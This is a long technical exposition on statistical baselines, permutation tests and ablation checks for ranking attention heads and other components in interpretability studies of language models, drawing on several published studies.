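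The third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the activations after the random layers explained 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so they had added some information about location.

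Random networks do well because they preserve much of the information in their input. Even with random embeddings, every token has its own vector, and a classifier can learn which vectors belong to words such as "awful". Harmful and harmless prompts contain different words, so a random network will separate them too. Separation is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that the trained model separates the prompts better than the random one does.

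Using trained embeddings in a random network makes the baseline stricter, because the comparison then tests only what the layers add. But a random network's activations have a different geometry from a trained model's. At the Pythia-160M layers with massive activations, noise alone gives a d of 0.15 with 100 prompts per set. In untrained copies, where no direction accounts for more than 5% of the variance, noise would give at least 0.63. On the fitting prompts, a trained model could therefore have a lower d than a random one for a reason unrelated to what it has learned.

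Beating a random network also does not show which explanation is right. The same paper describes a small system in which two units each copy the input and the output needs only one of them. An explanation that names either unit alone reproduces the output perfectly, but the two explanations contradict each other. Both would beat the baseline, because a random network would reproduce neither result. A researcher has to set each unit separately and watch the output to tell that the system uses both. The baseline does not rule out confounds either, because a trained model may have learned to represent a prompt's topic as well as its harmfulness.

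### Positions where nothing is decided

A component can affect almost everything a trained model does. A researcher can find such components by applying the same measurement at positions in the text where the decision of interest does not arise.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studies how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model writes each code one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. To measure a head's importance, Saha Roy replaced the head's output with its average over the document and recorded how much the model's preference for the chosen token fell. For the baseline, Saha Roy repeated the measurement at positions in ordinary prose, with a random letter in place of the chosen token.

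The model had no decision to make at those positions, yet 309 of the 1,600 heads had significant positive effects and 282 had significant negative ones, or 37% in total. These results had been corrected with the aim of keeping false positives to 5% of the discoveries, so few of them can be due to chance. The heads did affect the model's preference for the letter, but this effect was unrelated to choosing a code. With more data, even more heads would have been significant.

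Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's score at the prose positions from its score at the decisions. As a check, the same subtraction between two halves of the prose positions left no significant heads. This is good evidence that the corrected procedure does not produce false positives, but weaker evidence that the correction is the right size. The model predicts a code at the decisions and a word at the prose positions, so a head's general effect may differ between them.

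Subtraction also gives low ranks to heads that the model needs everywhere. For the first letter of a code, removing the 100 top-ranked heads reduced the model's preference by 160%, reversing it, and removing the 100 bottom-ranked heads reduced it by 157%. But when Saha Roy copied each group's outputs into a run on another patient's summary, the top heads restored 96% of the original choice, while the bottom heads pushed the model away from it.

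In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) measured how closely each head's output aligns with its own value vector, which is the information the head takes from the current token. As a baseline, they used value vectors from earlier tokens in the same text. Across nine models with 5,408 heads, this baseline accounted for 48–63% of the alignment. With an isotropic baseline, which has an expected cosine of zero, they would have attributed all of the alignment to the current token.

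For a difference-of-means ranking, the researcher can fit a second direction to two sets of harmless prompts on different topics and rank the heads again. Heads near the top of both rankings probably respond to differences between prompts in general.

### Random component sets

When a researcher selects several components, the natural comparison is with random sets of the same size. In Saha Roy's study, removing the top eight heads reduced the model's preference for the first letter by 62%, while removing eight random heads typically did not reduce it. But none of the top 40 heads for this decision were in the first 12 of the model's 40 layers, and 24 were in layers 24–31. A random set of 40 would have about 12 heads in the first range and eight in the second. Some of the top heads' advantage may therefore come from the layers they are in. Random heads from the same layers would be a stricter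 test, and in *HalluTracer* such heads did almost as well as the best ones.

Eftekharizadeh matched random components to the top-ranked ones by layer and kind (MLP or attention head). In an early test with 35 questions, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of an effect on the model's answer, 2.85 times as much as the matched sets. This advantage fell to 1.28 times when Eftekharizadeh scored the full sequence instead of a single position, and one random component alone reproduced 104% of the effect.

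Matching on size matters because many statistics change with the number of components. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit, or set of connections between components supposed to account for a behaviour, that GPT-2 small uses to name the recipient of a gift. Varying the method, metric and other defensible settings gave 7,561 usable results. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread.

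The statements disagreed for 73.2% of pairs of results from discovered circuits, compared with 67.7% for random circuits with the same mix of sizes. This suggests that the discovered circuits were less consistent than chance. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits disagreed less often than the random ones, at 27.5% versus 42.3%.

The pooled comparison was misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model. All such circuits produce the same statement, which lowered the overall disagreement among random circuits.

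The corrected figures combine circuit sizes that gave opposite results. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones at 10 to 200 connections, but less consistent at 500 to 2,000, where the random circuits could hardly disagree. Circuits with 10 connections account for about 87% of the disagreements between discovered circuits of equal size, so they largely determine the corrected result. Mahale recommends reporting results for each size separately. A researcher ranking heads can likewise report results for each number of heads selected, and should check that the random sets can produce more than one outcome.

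## Running a permutation test over all components

A permutation test turns the shuffled-label baseline into a p-value. The researcher repeats the whole procedure under many random relabellings and measures how often the result is at least as strong as the one from the true labels.

### The procedure

For the running example, with 100 unpaired prompts in each set, the steps are:

1. Record every head's activations on all 200 prompts, fit the direction and score every head.
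2. Reassign the 200 labels at random, keeping 100 in each set.
3. Refit the direction with the new labels. The per-head procedure refits all 1,024 directions.
4. Score every head along the new direction, again with the new labels.
5. Repeat every choice that depended on the labels, such as picking a layer or deciding how many heads to keep.
6. Record the largest score.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 B times, for example 999.
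8. For each head, count the shuffles in which the largest score was at least as high as that head's real score. If there are b of them, the head's p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The model runs only once per prompt, because a shuffle only changes how the researcher averages the recorded activations.

Step 5 is the easiest to forget. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on analysing brain scans, applies its enhancement step to every permuted image, making the step part of the test statistic.

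*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports a permutation test that does not seem to account for selecting the top-scoring heads. The goal was to find heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has appeared earlier in the text. The four highest-scoring of the 144 heads had a higher average score than any of 10,000 random groups of four, which gave p < 0.0001. But the top four heads always have the highest average of all 17 million possible groups, so noise would almost always give the same p-value. The scores themselves are better evidence, since all four were more than 30 times the baseline and no other head exceeded it. However, further controls showed that one of the four attends to earlier text in general.

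### Why the direction has to be refitted

If the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps the original direction, the comparison unfairly favors the real labels, because the direction was fitted to them. The table shows the effect in the per-head procedure when no head separates the sets, assuming the heads vary independently.

| Noise in each head | Typical d with the real labels | Typical largest d after shuffling, original directions | Typical largest d after shuffling, refitted directions |
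|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Isotropic, 128 dimensions | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Nearly all 1,024 heads would exceed the shuffled maximum computed with the original directions. With refitted directions, the top head in the running example (d = 1.5) is below the typical maximum for isotropic noise and only slightly above the typical maximum for noise with a participation ratio of 50.

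Scoring only prompts that were not used in the fit reduces the error but does not eliminate it. In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026) trained linear classifiers on the residual stream to test whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Each classifier scored only questions it had not been fitted on. In simulations with no true difference, resampling the questions while keeping the fitted classifier gave false positives in 3.0–8.7% of runs, depending on the settings. Shuffling the labels and refitting the classifier gave them in 2.0–2.5% of runs, below the nominal 5%.

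The same rule applies to any other quantity the researcher estimates from the data. In tests on real models, Florian Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from each result and at first treated the baseline as known. When he estimated it again from different random splits, the baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results did. Allowing for this variation raised his only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

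If the direction was fitted on separate prompts, the researcher can keep it fixed and shuffle only the labels of the held-out prompts, because those prompts had no influence on the direction. With cross-fitting, the researcher has to refit the direction in every fold after each shuffle.

### DiProPerm

Statisticians developed this test for data with more dimensions than observations. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) called it DiProPerm, after its three steps, in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*. The researcher finds a direction that separates two groups, projects the data onto it and computes a statistic, then shuffles the labels and repeats the first two steps.

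Wei and colleagues compared the activity of 9,674 genes in subtypes of breast cancer. Two subtypes in a sample of 50 patients did not overlap along the fitted direction, but the difference was not significant. In another sample, of 80 patients, two broader groups overlapped slightly and the difference was highly significant. The amount of visible overlap between two groups is therefore a poor guide to whether they really differ.

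DiProPerm is exact as a test of whether two groups come from the same distribution, so its false positive rate is correct at any sample size. This follows from exchangeability, which also keeps the sign-flip test valid even though the flipped directions are partly aligned with the real one.

The permutation test can give false positives if the question is only whether the means are equal. Wei and colleagues drew two groups of 50 points with the same mean, but with ten times the standard deviation in one group. They fitted a difference-of-means direction and computed a t-statistic, which for two groups of n points each is Cohen's d multiplied by √(n/2). As the number of dimensions grew, the t-statistic grew under the real labels but not under shuffled ones, so the test would nearly always report a difference.

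This happens because each point pulls its own group's average towards itself, and points far from the centre pull harder. Unlike the real groups, a shuffled group mixes points from the narrow and wide distributions, and those from the wide distribution land further along the fitted direction. This increases the spread within the group and lowers d.

In the running example, suppose that both prompt sets have the same mean and isotropic noise, but one has twice the standard deviation. Along the whole-stream direction, d is about 9.05 with the real labels and only 3.1 with shuffled ones. For a single head, d is 1.6 with the real labels and 1.4 with shuffled ones. A significant d could therefore arise just because the harmless prompts cover a wider range of topics than the harmful ones.

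The raw difference in means avoids this problem if the data are normal and the sets are the same size. Wei and colleagues proved that the permutation test of equal means is then exact, even when the covariances differ. It is not exact for sets of different sizes. For example, if one set had 150 prompts and the other had 50 with twice the standard deviation, the real difference vector would be about 36% longer than the shuffled ones even if the means were equal.

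The raw difference also works when data piling makes d infinite under every labelling. Allmon and colleagues use it by default in their DiProPerm software.

### A reference for the top of the ranking

The largest of many scores is high even when the researcher fixes the direction in advance. With 100 prompts per set and no true difference, a typical head has an absolute d of about 0.1. A single head chosen beforehand would need an absolute d of 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, and about 51 of the 1,024 heads will exceed that threshold by chance. The largest absolute d across all heads is typically about 0.5, and it exceeds 0.59 in 5% of runs.

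Comparing each head's score with the shuffled maxima corrects for this. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, at least one test gives a false positive exactly when the largest score exceeds the threshold, so a threshold that the maximum exceeds in only 5% of shuffles limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA* credits the method to Westfall and Young. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* points out that the method requires no further assumptions, unlike parametric corrections.

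Each shuffle moves a prompt's label for all heads at once, so it preserves the correlations between heads. If the 32 heads in each layer varied together perfectly, there would be only 32 independent scores, and the threshold would fall from 0.59 to about 0.45. The threshold from a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of heads, would stay at 0.59.

If some heads score much higher than others under shuffled labels, a single maximum makes the threshold too strict for the rest. In the per-head procedure, for example, heads with a high participation ratio would set the threshold for every head. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes an alternative that converts each score to a p-value and records the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

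This needs far more shuffles. With 999 shuffles and 1,024 independent heads, at least one head reaches its own highest score in about 64% of labellings, so even a head whose real score beats all its shuffled scores gets a corrected p-value of 0.64. An option that needs fewer shuffles is to subtract each head's mean score across all labellings, including the real one, and divide by its standard deviation across the same labellings. Standardizing across heads within a single run would bring back the problem that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found with sparse-autoencoder features.

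How the researcher fitted the direction determines what a significant result means for a single head. In the per-head procedure, a head's score depends only on its own activations, so the 5% limit applies to heads without a difference even when other heads have one. With a shared direction, every score depends on the whole stream, so the limit is strictly guaranteed only when no part of the stream differs between the sets.

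False discovery rate control is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the selected heads, rather than the chance of having any. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the heads' individual p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05 × k/1,024, and selects the k heads with the smallest p-values. This works for choosing heads to test by intervention, but a claim about one named head needs the stricter test based on the maximum.

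With 999 shuffles, no head's p-value can be below 0.001, so the Benjamini–Hochberg method selects either no heads or at least 21. Selecting a single head would take at least 20,479 shuffles. A test based on the maximum across heads can reach the 5% level with only 19 shuffles, though a p-value from so few is imprecise.

### The winner's effect size

Even when the top head's effect is real, its measured size is usually too large, because a head is more likely to rank first if its measurement error is positive. Suppose the heads' true values of d have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researcher measures them along a fixed direction on 100 new prompts per set. The top head will have a measured d of about 0.80 but a true d of only about 0.53.

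A strict threshold also inflates measured effect sizes. A head with a true d of 0.5 passes the 0.59 threshold about 27% of the time, and its measured d averages 0.67 when it does.

The permutation test corrects the p-value but not the effect size. Subtracting the average shuffled score doesn't correct the effect size either. The isotropic head with a true d of 0.8 has a measured d of 1.79 on its fitting prompts, and subtracting the average shuffled score of 1.6 leaves only 0.19. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root does work, since √(1.79² − 1.6²) is about 0.8, but the researcher still needs new prompts to remove the bias from choosing the highest-scoring head.

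The order of the heads is also uncertain. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, derived a bound on the largest error across all heads when the direction is fixed. In the running example, there is a 95% probability that no head's raw contribution is off by more than about 0.65 within-class standard deviations. Their theorem therefore guarantees the correct top eight only if the eighth and ninth heads truly differ by more than 1.3 standard deviations. The bound is conservative, but few rankings are likely to have a gap that large.

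### What to shuffle

The researcher should shuffle the largest units that are independent of one another. For unrelated prompts, these units are the individual prompts. For matched pairs, the researcher swaps the labels within each pair.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extends the permutation test to clusters of related measurements. It computes one paired difference per cluster and flips the signs of these differences 10,000 times.

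Tokens from the same prompt are not independent, because neighbouring activations share most of their context. Suppose a researcher uses 50 tokens from each of the 200 prompts, and a head's projections onto a fixed direction correlate at 0.5 between tokens of the same prompt. Shuffling the 10,000 tokens individually gives values of d with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the true sampling error is about 0.10. About 70% of heads with no effect would appear significant at the 5% level.

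Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings over time. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares four ways to test whether brain activity follows a natural stimulus. Shuffling individual time points destroyed the signal's correlation over time and made the null distribution too narrow. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* recommends shuffling blocks of at least 20 measurements, because shorter blocks tend to give more false positives.

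When prompts are written from templates, the way to shuffle labels depends on whether each template appears in both sets. If every template does, the researcher can shuffle labels within each template. If each template belongs to only one set, all its prompts must keep the same label as each other, so three templates per set allow only 20 labellings. Swapping the two sets reverses the direction but leaves every score unchanged, so there are only ten different results and the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1.

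### P-values and their limits

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both b and B. If the sets don't differ, the real labelling is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 labellings, so the chance that b or fewer shuffles match it is (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if all the labellings give different results. Independent shuffles can repeat, which makes the formula slightly too cautious, but this hardly matters with about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to divide 200 prompts into two equal sets.

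Many programs use b/B instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth calculate that testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would give about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had an effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because any multiple of zero is zero. With 1,024 heads and 1,000 shuffles, about one head would get a p-value of zero even if no head had an effect.

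With B shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. To compare results that reach this minimum, researchers often report how many standard deviations the real score lies above the average shuffled one. Wei and colleagues suggest this when no shuffled score is higher than the real one, although they don't assume that the shuffled scores are normally distributed. In an example with 50 mushrooms, Allmon and colleagues found that the difference between edible and poisonous ones was 13.2 standard deviations above the shuffled average. A normal distribution would give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, but their 1,000 shuffles can't give one below about 0.001.

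The normal approximation is especially poor for maxima, which have a long upper tail. With a fixed direction and 1,024 independent heads, the shuffled maxima have a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. A head with d = 0.75 is about five standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal curve, a maximum at least that large would occur once in several million shuffles, but it actually occurs about once in 3,000.

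A large number of standard deviations may also reflect a large sample. With 20,000 held-out prompts per set, a head with d = 0.1 lies ten standard deviations above zero, but a random prompt from one set projects higher than a random prompt from the other only 53% of the time. The researcher therefore also needs to set a minimum effect in advance, like the threshold τ in McCarthy and Smyth's test. When few rearrangements are possible, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses such a minimum as the main criterion and the permutation test as supporting evidence.

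### Two published uses

Li and colleagues repeated an unusually complete selection procedure. They gave Pythia-410M sequences containing different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. To find the attention heads responsible, they ranked all 384 by their direct contribution to that preference, kept 192, reduced these to 48 by intervening on each, and then searched for a set of up to 12. They scored the final set by how much of the count effect disappeared when they removed it, and how much of the effect they could reproduce by replacing its outputs with averages from the other condition.

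The permutation test randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within matched pairs and reran the whole search 99 times. The real score was 2.69 (95% interval 2.55 to 2.80). No relabelled run reached it, so p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 runs. The true chance of a relabelled run reaching the real score could still be as high as 3.7%, the upper end of its 95% interval. The researchers planned to correct for testing four ways of ordering the symbols, but three orderings always produced the same pair of prompts, so they could test only one.

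The test avoids selection bias but is easier to pass than it appears. By definition, the score cannot exceed the count effect in the same data. That effect was about 3.2 logits in the main experiment, but random swaps across its 96 pairs would typically leave only about 0.3, so a relabelled run could hardly reach 2.69, whichever heads it selected. The result mainly confirms that the counts affect the answer. Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers gives better evidence for the selection. In the main experiment, removing the selected heads eliminated 87% of the count effect, while removing the random ones eliminated 7%.

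In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) used permutations to account for the analyst's choices. He studied 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B and named four that each ranked first or second in importance for at least one non-language task, such as copying strings of bits. All four were also among the 38 heads that attended most strongly to matching words in English text. Four heads chosen at random would all be in that group with probability 0.0013.

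He then shuffled the text scores among the heads 10,000 times, under four assumptions about how much freedom the analyst had.

| Choices allowed for | p-value |
|---|---|
| One text score, top 38 heads | 0.0013 |
| Best of three text scores, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| One text score, best of three cutoffs (30, 38 or 50) | 0.0037 |
| Best of three scores and three cutoffs | 0.0133 |

Allowing for both choices made the p-value ten times higher, but the result was still significant. The value in the second row looks too low, because choosing the best of three unrelated scores should roughly triple the p-value, to about 0.004.

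The shuffles also kept the four named heads fixed, leaving out a fifth head that had been among the two most important for a task but ranked only 114th on the text score. Counting four successes out of five, Bektursun calculated a probability of 0.006 for the original score and cutoff. Also accounting for the choice among three scores and three cutoffs would raise this to about 0.05, if the scores are unrelated.

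Shuffling scores among heads tests whether two rankings agree, not whether two prompt sets differ, and it assumes all the heads are interchangeable. Three of the four named heads are in the same layer, so the agreement could come partly from differences between layers. Shuffling scores only within each layer would test this. Bektursun examined one layer separately, using a robot-control task, and found that removing heads with higher text scores tended to do less damage.

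## Checking the ranking by intervening on the model

A head can separate two sets of prompts on new data, and do so by more than it does under any shuffling of the labels, but still have no effect on the model's behaviour. Later layers may not use what the head adds to the residual stream, or other heads may add the same information. A ranking can't show whether the head has an effect because it uses only recorded activations. To find out, the researcher has to change the head's output and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.

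Intervening on components takes far longer than ranking them. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the *reward-lens* library takes about ten seconds to score every component for one pair of answers, but about 30 minutes to intervene on all 64 attention and MLP layers. It would therefore help to know whether a component with high separation is at least likely to have an effect.

### Separation and steering

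Most of the evidence comes from steering experiments. These compare two sets' separation along a difference-of-means direction with how much steering along that direction changes the model's answers.

Joschka Braun made this comparison for 36 datasets at one layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Datasets with a higher Cohen's d had larger average steering effects and a smaller share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets. Braun computed d on the same prompts used to fit the direction, which inflates it, but measured steering on 500 other prompts. Every direction came from the same number of prompts, so the inflation is unlikely to have created the correlation.

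Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models, 38 datasets and many layers. They measured separation as

SNR = |r|² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂)

where r is the difference between the two averages and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the two sets. This signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. The correlation was 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset, and also 0.74 after they controlled for the layer.

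Unlike d, the SNR counts the variance in every direction. With n unpaired prompts per set and no true difference, noise alone produces an SNR of about 1/n whatever the participation ratio, or about 0.01 for 100 prompts per set. In the earlier example with 50 high-variance eigenvectors and a true d of 2, the true SNR is 0.04.

Part of the relation between separation and steerability comes from how the two are measured. Both studies define steerability as the change in the model's preference between two answers per unit of a multiplier, and the multiplier applies to r at its full length. If r is twice as long, the push is twice as strong, even if the model is no more sensitive to the direction. In Braun's data, r was roughly twice as long for the most steerable datasets as for the least steerable ones. Length can't explain the whole relation, though, because a longer push shouldn't change which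 prompts move the wrong way, at least while the response is roughly linear.

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a high SNR means the fitted direction is close to the true one. In synthetic data with a known direction, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the fitted and true directions. If so, steering can fail because the researcher estimated the direction badly, even if the model uses the behaviour's true direction. They note that their results are correlations, and that a third factor could produce both good separation and good steering.

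Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relation across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). For that sample size, the 95% interval is about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a correlation as strong as 0.76. But they measured separation differently, as a plain difference not divided by the spread. They describe it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores.

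GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the steered answers expressed each trait, and Bas and Novak measured success by the average score instead of the change from unsteered answers. A trait that the model shows without steering would therefore score well. Trait scores also rose and then fell as the push got stronger, so a longer vector could overshoot.

Raw separation may predict poorly because it partly reflects noise. In another of their results, the raw difference shrank as they added examples, but steering improved. Fitting noise would produce this pattern, because it inflates the difference less when there are more examples.

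Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared layers in three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer, they measured how accurately a classifier recognised emotions and how much a push along an emotion direction changed the model's text. The layer with the most accurate classifier was 7, 10 and 9 layers away from the layer where the push had the most effect. The two measures were still positively correlated across layers, at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36, so classifier accuracy was somewhat informative about the effect of the push.

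In Qwen2.5-Omni, the classifier did best at the last layer, where a push has no later layers to act on. A push there raised the measured probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random push. Wang and colleagues report that steering elsewhere was 26 times as effective, but they compare a push at four layers with a push at one. A single push at layer 18 was about seven times as effective as one at the last layer. Both ratios are very imprecise, because the true effect at the last layer could easily be zero. The steering peak in MiniCPM-o is also uncertain, since even a push at four layers had no clear effect on joy.

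*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a milder mismatch in Chameleon-7B. A classifier that used only the projection onto one direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15 and perfectly accurate at layer 5, where intervening had its largest effect. The classifier's accuracy could therefore narrow the choice of layers, but identifying the layer with the largest effect still required intervening.

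| Study | Measure of separation | Measure of steering | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Cohen's d along the direction | Change in preference between two answers | Higher d, stronger and more reliable steering |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Squared difference divided by total variance | Change in preference between two answers | r = 0.76 |
| Bas and Novak | Difference without standardization | Average trait score of steered text | r = −0.045 |
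| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of an emotion classifier at each layer | Change in emotion, with the push scaled to the layer's activations | r = 0.36 to 0.55, with peaks 7 to 10 layers apart |

These results are compatible because standardized separation predicts fairly well which behaviours a researcher can steer, but predicts poorly which exact layer to steer. Steering is also imperfect evidence, because it can change behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

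None of the four studies ranks individual heads. Steering changes the whole residual stream, so it tests how later layers use a direction, regardless of which components produced the activation along it. In the running example, steering along the shared direction would have the same effect whether head A or head B supplied most of the difference present without steering.

### Evidence on individual components

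There is less evidence on components, and it is less encouraging. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in two ways: by their alignment with a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and by their causal effect on the model's output. The rank correlation was only 0.10. Removing features that scored well on both changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only aligned with the direction and 1% for random features.

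Alignment was therefore better than chance, but it mostly selected features with little effect. Tiwari and colleagues found many more of the important features when they combined alignment with statistics on how the features activate. This is consistent with the argument for raw contributions, which reflect the size of a component's output as well as its alignment.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tested their influence score, described earlier, on attention heads. For each of the model's two classes, attacks and benign prompts, they selected six heads by projection onto the classifier's output direction, six by relative weight in the residual stream, and six by the product of the two. They then removed each group and measured the fall in F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The full model's F1 was about 0.912.

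| Heads selected for their role in | Projection alone | Weight alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Recognising benign prompts | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The combined score did best for attacks, but projection alone did best for benign prompts. Bouger and colleagues conclude that their score identifies heads with a measurable causal role. However, they did not remove random heads for comparison, so removing any six heads might have had a similar effect.

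Another reason for doubt is that removing the six heads with the strongest projection for benign prompts mainly changed the results for attacks. The model missed 273 more attacks, out of about 10,000, and recognised 47 more benign prompts.

*reward-lens* compares two rankings of whole attention and MLP layers in two models that grade answers. For one pair of answers in each of three categories, it ranks the 64 layers by their contribution to the grade and by the effect of activation patching, which here replaces a layer's output with its output for the other answer. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in the first model and −0.027 in the second. For the helpfulness pair in the first model, the last three MLP layers had the largest contributions, but patching them barely changed the grade, while patching the first MLP layer changed it by 30.31.

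The paper attributes the mismatch between the ranking and the patching results to parallel paths that make up for the loss of a late MLP layer. That can't be true of the last MLP layer, because only the normalization and the grading vector follow it. If its output differed between the answers by the amount in the ranking, swapping it should have changed the grade by a similar amount. Perhaps the ranking used contributions to a single answer's grade, in which case a layer that adds the same amount to both grades would rank highly and have no patching effect. The mismatch could also arise if the answers had different lengths and the swap therefore missed the final token, where the model computes the grade.

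The large effect of the first MLP layer is also hard to interpret. Its output still depends mainly on the individual tokens, so swapping it across the whole sequence may do little more than garble the text. Grades in the helpfulness category differed by only 6.4 on average, so a change of 30.31 looks more like damage than like transferring the preference. Because the test used only one pair per category, it is good evidence that the two rankings can disagree but weak evidence about how often they do.

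### Designing the ablation

For a ranking of heads, a fair test by ablation has these steps:

1. Choose the heads, the measure of behaviour and the smallest effect that would matter before looking at the held-out prompts.
2. Compute each head's average output over the two sets, weighting the sets equally.
3. On the held-out prompts, replace the head's vector aₕ with this average before the matrix Wₕ maps it into the stream.
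4. Measure the change in behaviour on a continuous scale.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for random heads from the same layers.
6. Repeat the test on a control task that the model can do but that doesn't involve the behaviour.

Replacing a head's output with its average removes only the variation between prompts, while replacing it with zero also removes the constant part. Suppose head A's projections lie near 3 in both sets. Setting its output to zero then shifts the stream by about 3 units on every prompt, which is about 150 times the difference of 0.02 that put A in the ranking. Any change in behaviour could come from that shift rather than from the difference.

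Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a common way of coding step 3 zeroes numbers after the heads have already been mixed together. Software usually joins the vectors of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Each head has its own block of numbers before the multiplication, but afterwards every number can contain contributions from all the heads. In the running example, zeroing 128 of the 4,096 numbers after the multiplication would remove a small piece of all 32 heads in the layer and leave most of the intended head in place.

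Huang found this error in existing code and measured its effect in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on the task of completing a repeated sequence of four words. Scores from the faulty and corrected versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common. A simple check is to confirm that the intervention changes only the intended block before the multiplication, and that switching it off restores the model's original output.

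Measuring behaviour by accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the sequences correctly, so intervening on a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct word, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Low numerical precision can also hide effects. *HydraHead* (2026) computes head scores in a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16, because bfloat16 can give the same score to heads that differ.

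Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 sequences and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of them lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 0.66. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers as the selected five. None of 1,000 random groups of either kind reached 0.412. These averages are for heads removed one at a time, so they don't show what happens when all five are removed together.

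The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Huang used simple addition as a control task and subtracted the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing a head also hurt performance on addition by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as on copying. Random heads had an average difference of 0.011 nats, and the result was not significant (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The difference was significant in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

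Addition was not an ideal control, because GPT-2 small answered none of the questions correctly. Ablation could not lower its accuracy, and the change in log-probability may only reflect how readily the model produces numbers. Four of the five heads were also in the first two layers, where a head can affect the processing of almost any text. Huang therefore claims a reproducible effect larger than that of matched heads, but does not claim to have found a mechanism for copying. The ablations used zeros, and Huang says that replacing with averages instead still needs to be tested.

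### How stable the causal scores are

An ablation score is itself an estimate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. Faster methods, which estimate the effect from gradients instead of running each intervention, often had a standard deviation larger than the average effect.

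Even with this much variation, a researcher can measure one component's average effect well. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 5% of the average effect for the exact method and at least 10% for an approximation whose standard deviation exceeds the average. But components with similar effects can easily swap ranks, and near a cutoff these small changes affect which components are selected. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and repeated a fast selection method, the average overlap between two selections was 0.561. They defined overlap as the number of connections the two selections share divided by the number that appear in at least one, so two selections of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for a stable selection, which corresponds to sharing 89%.

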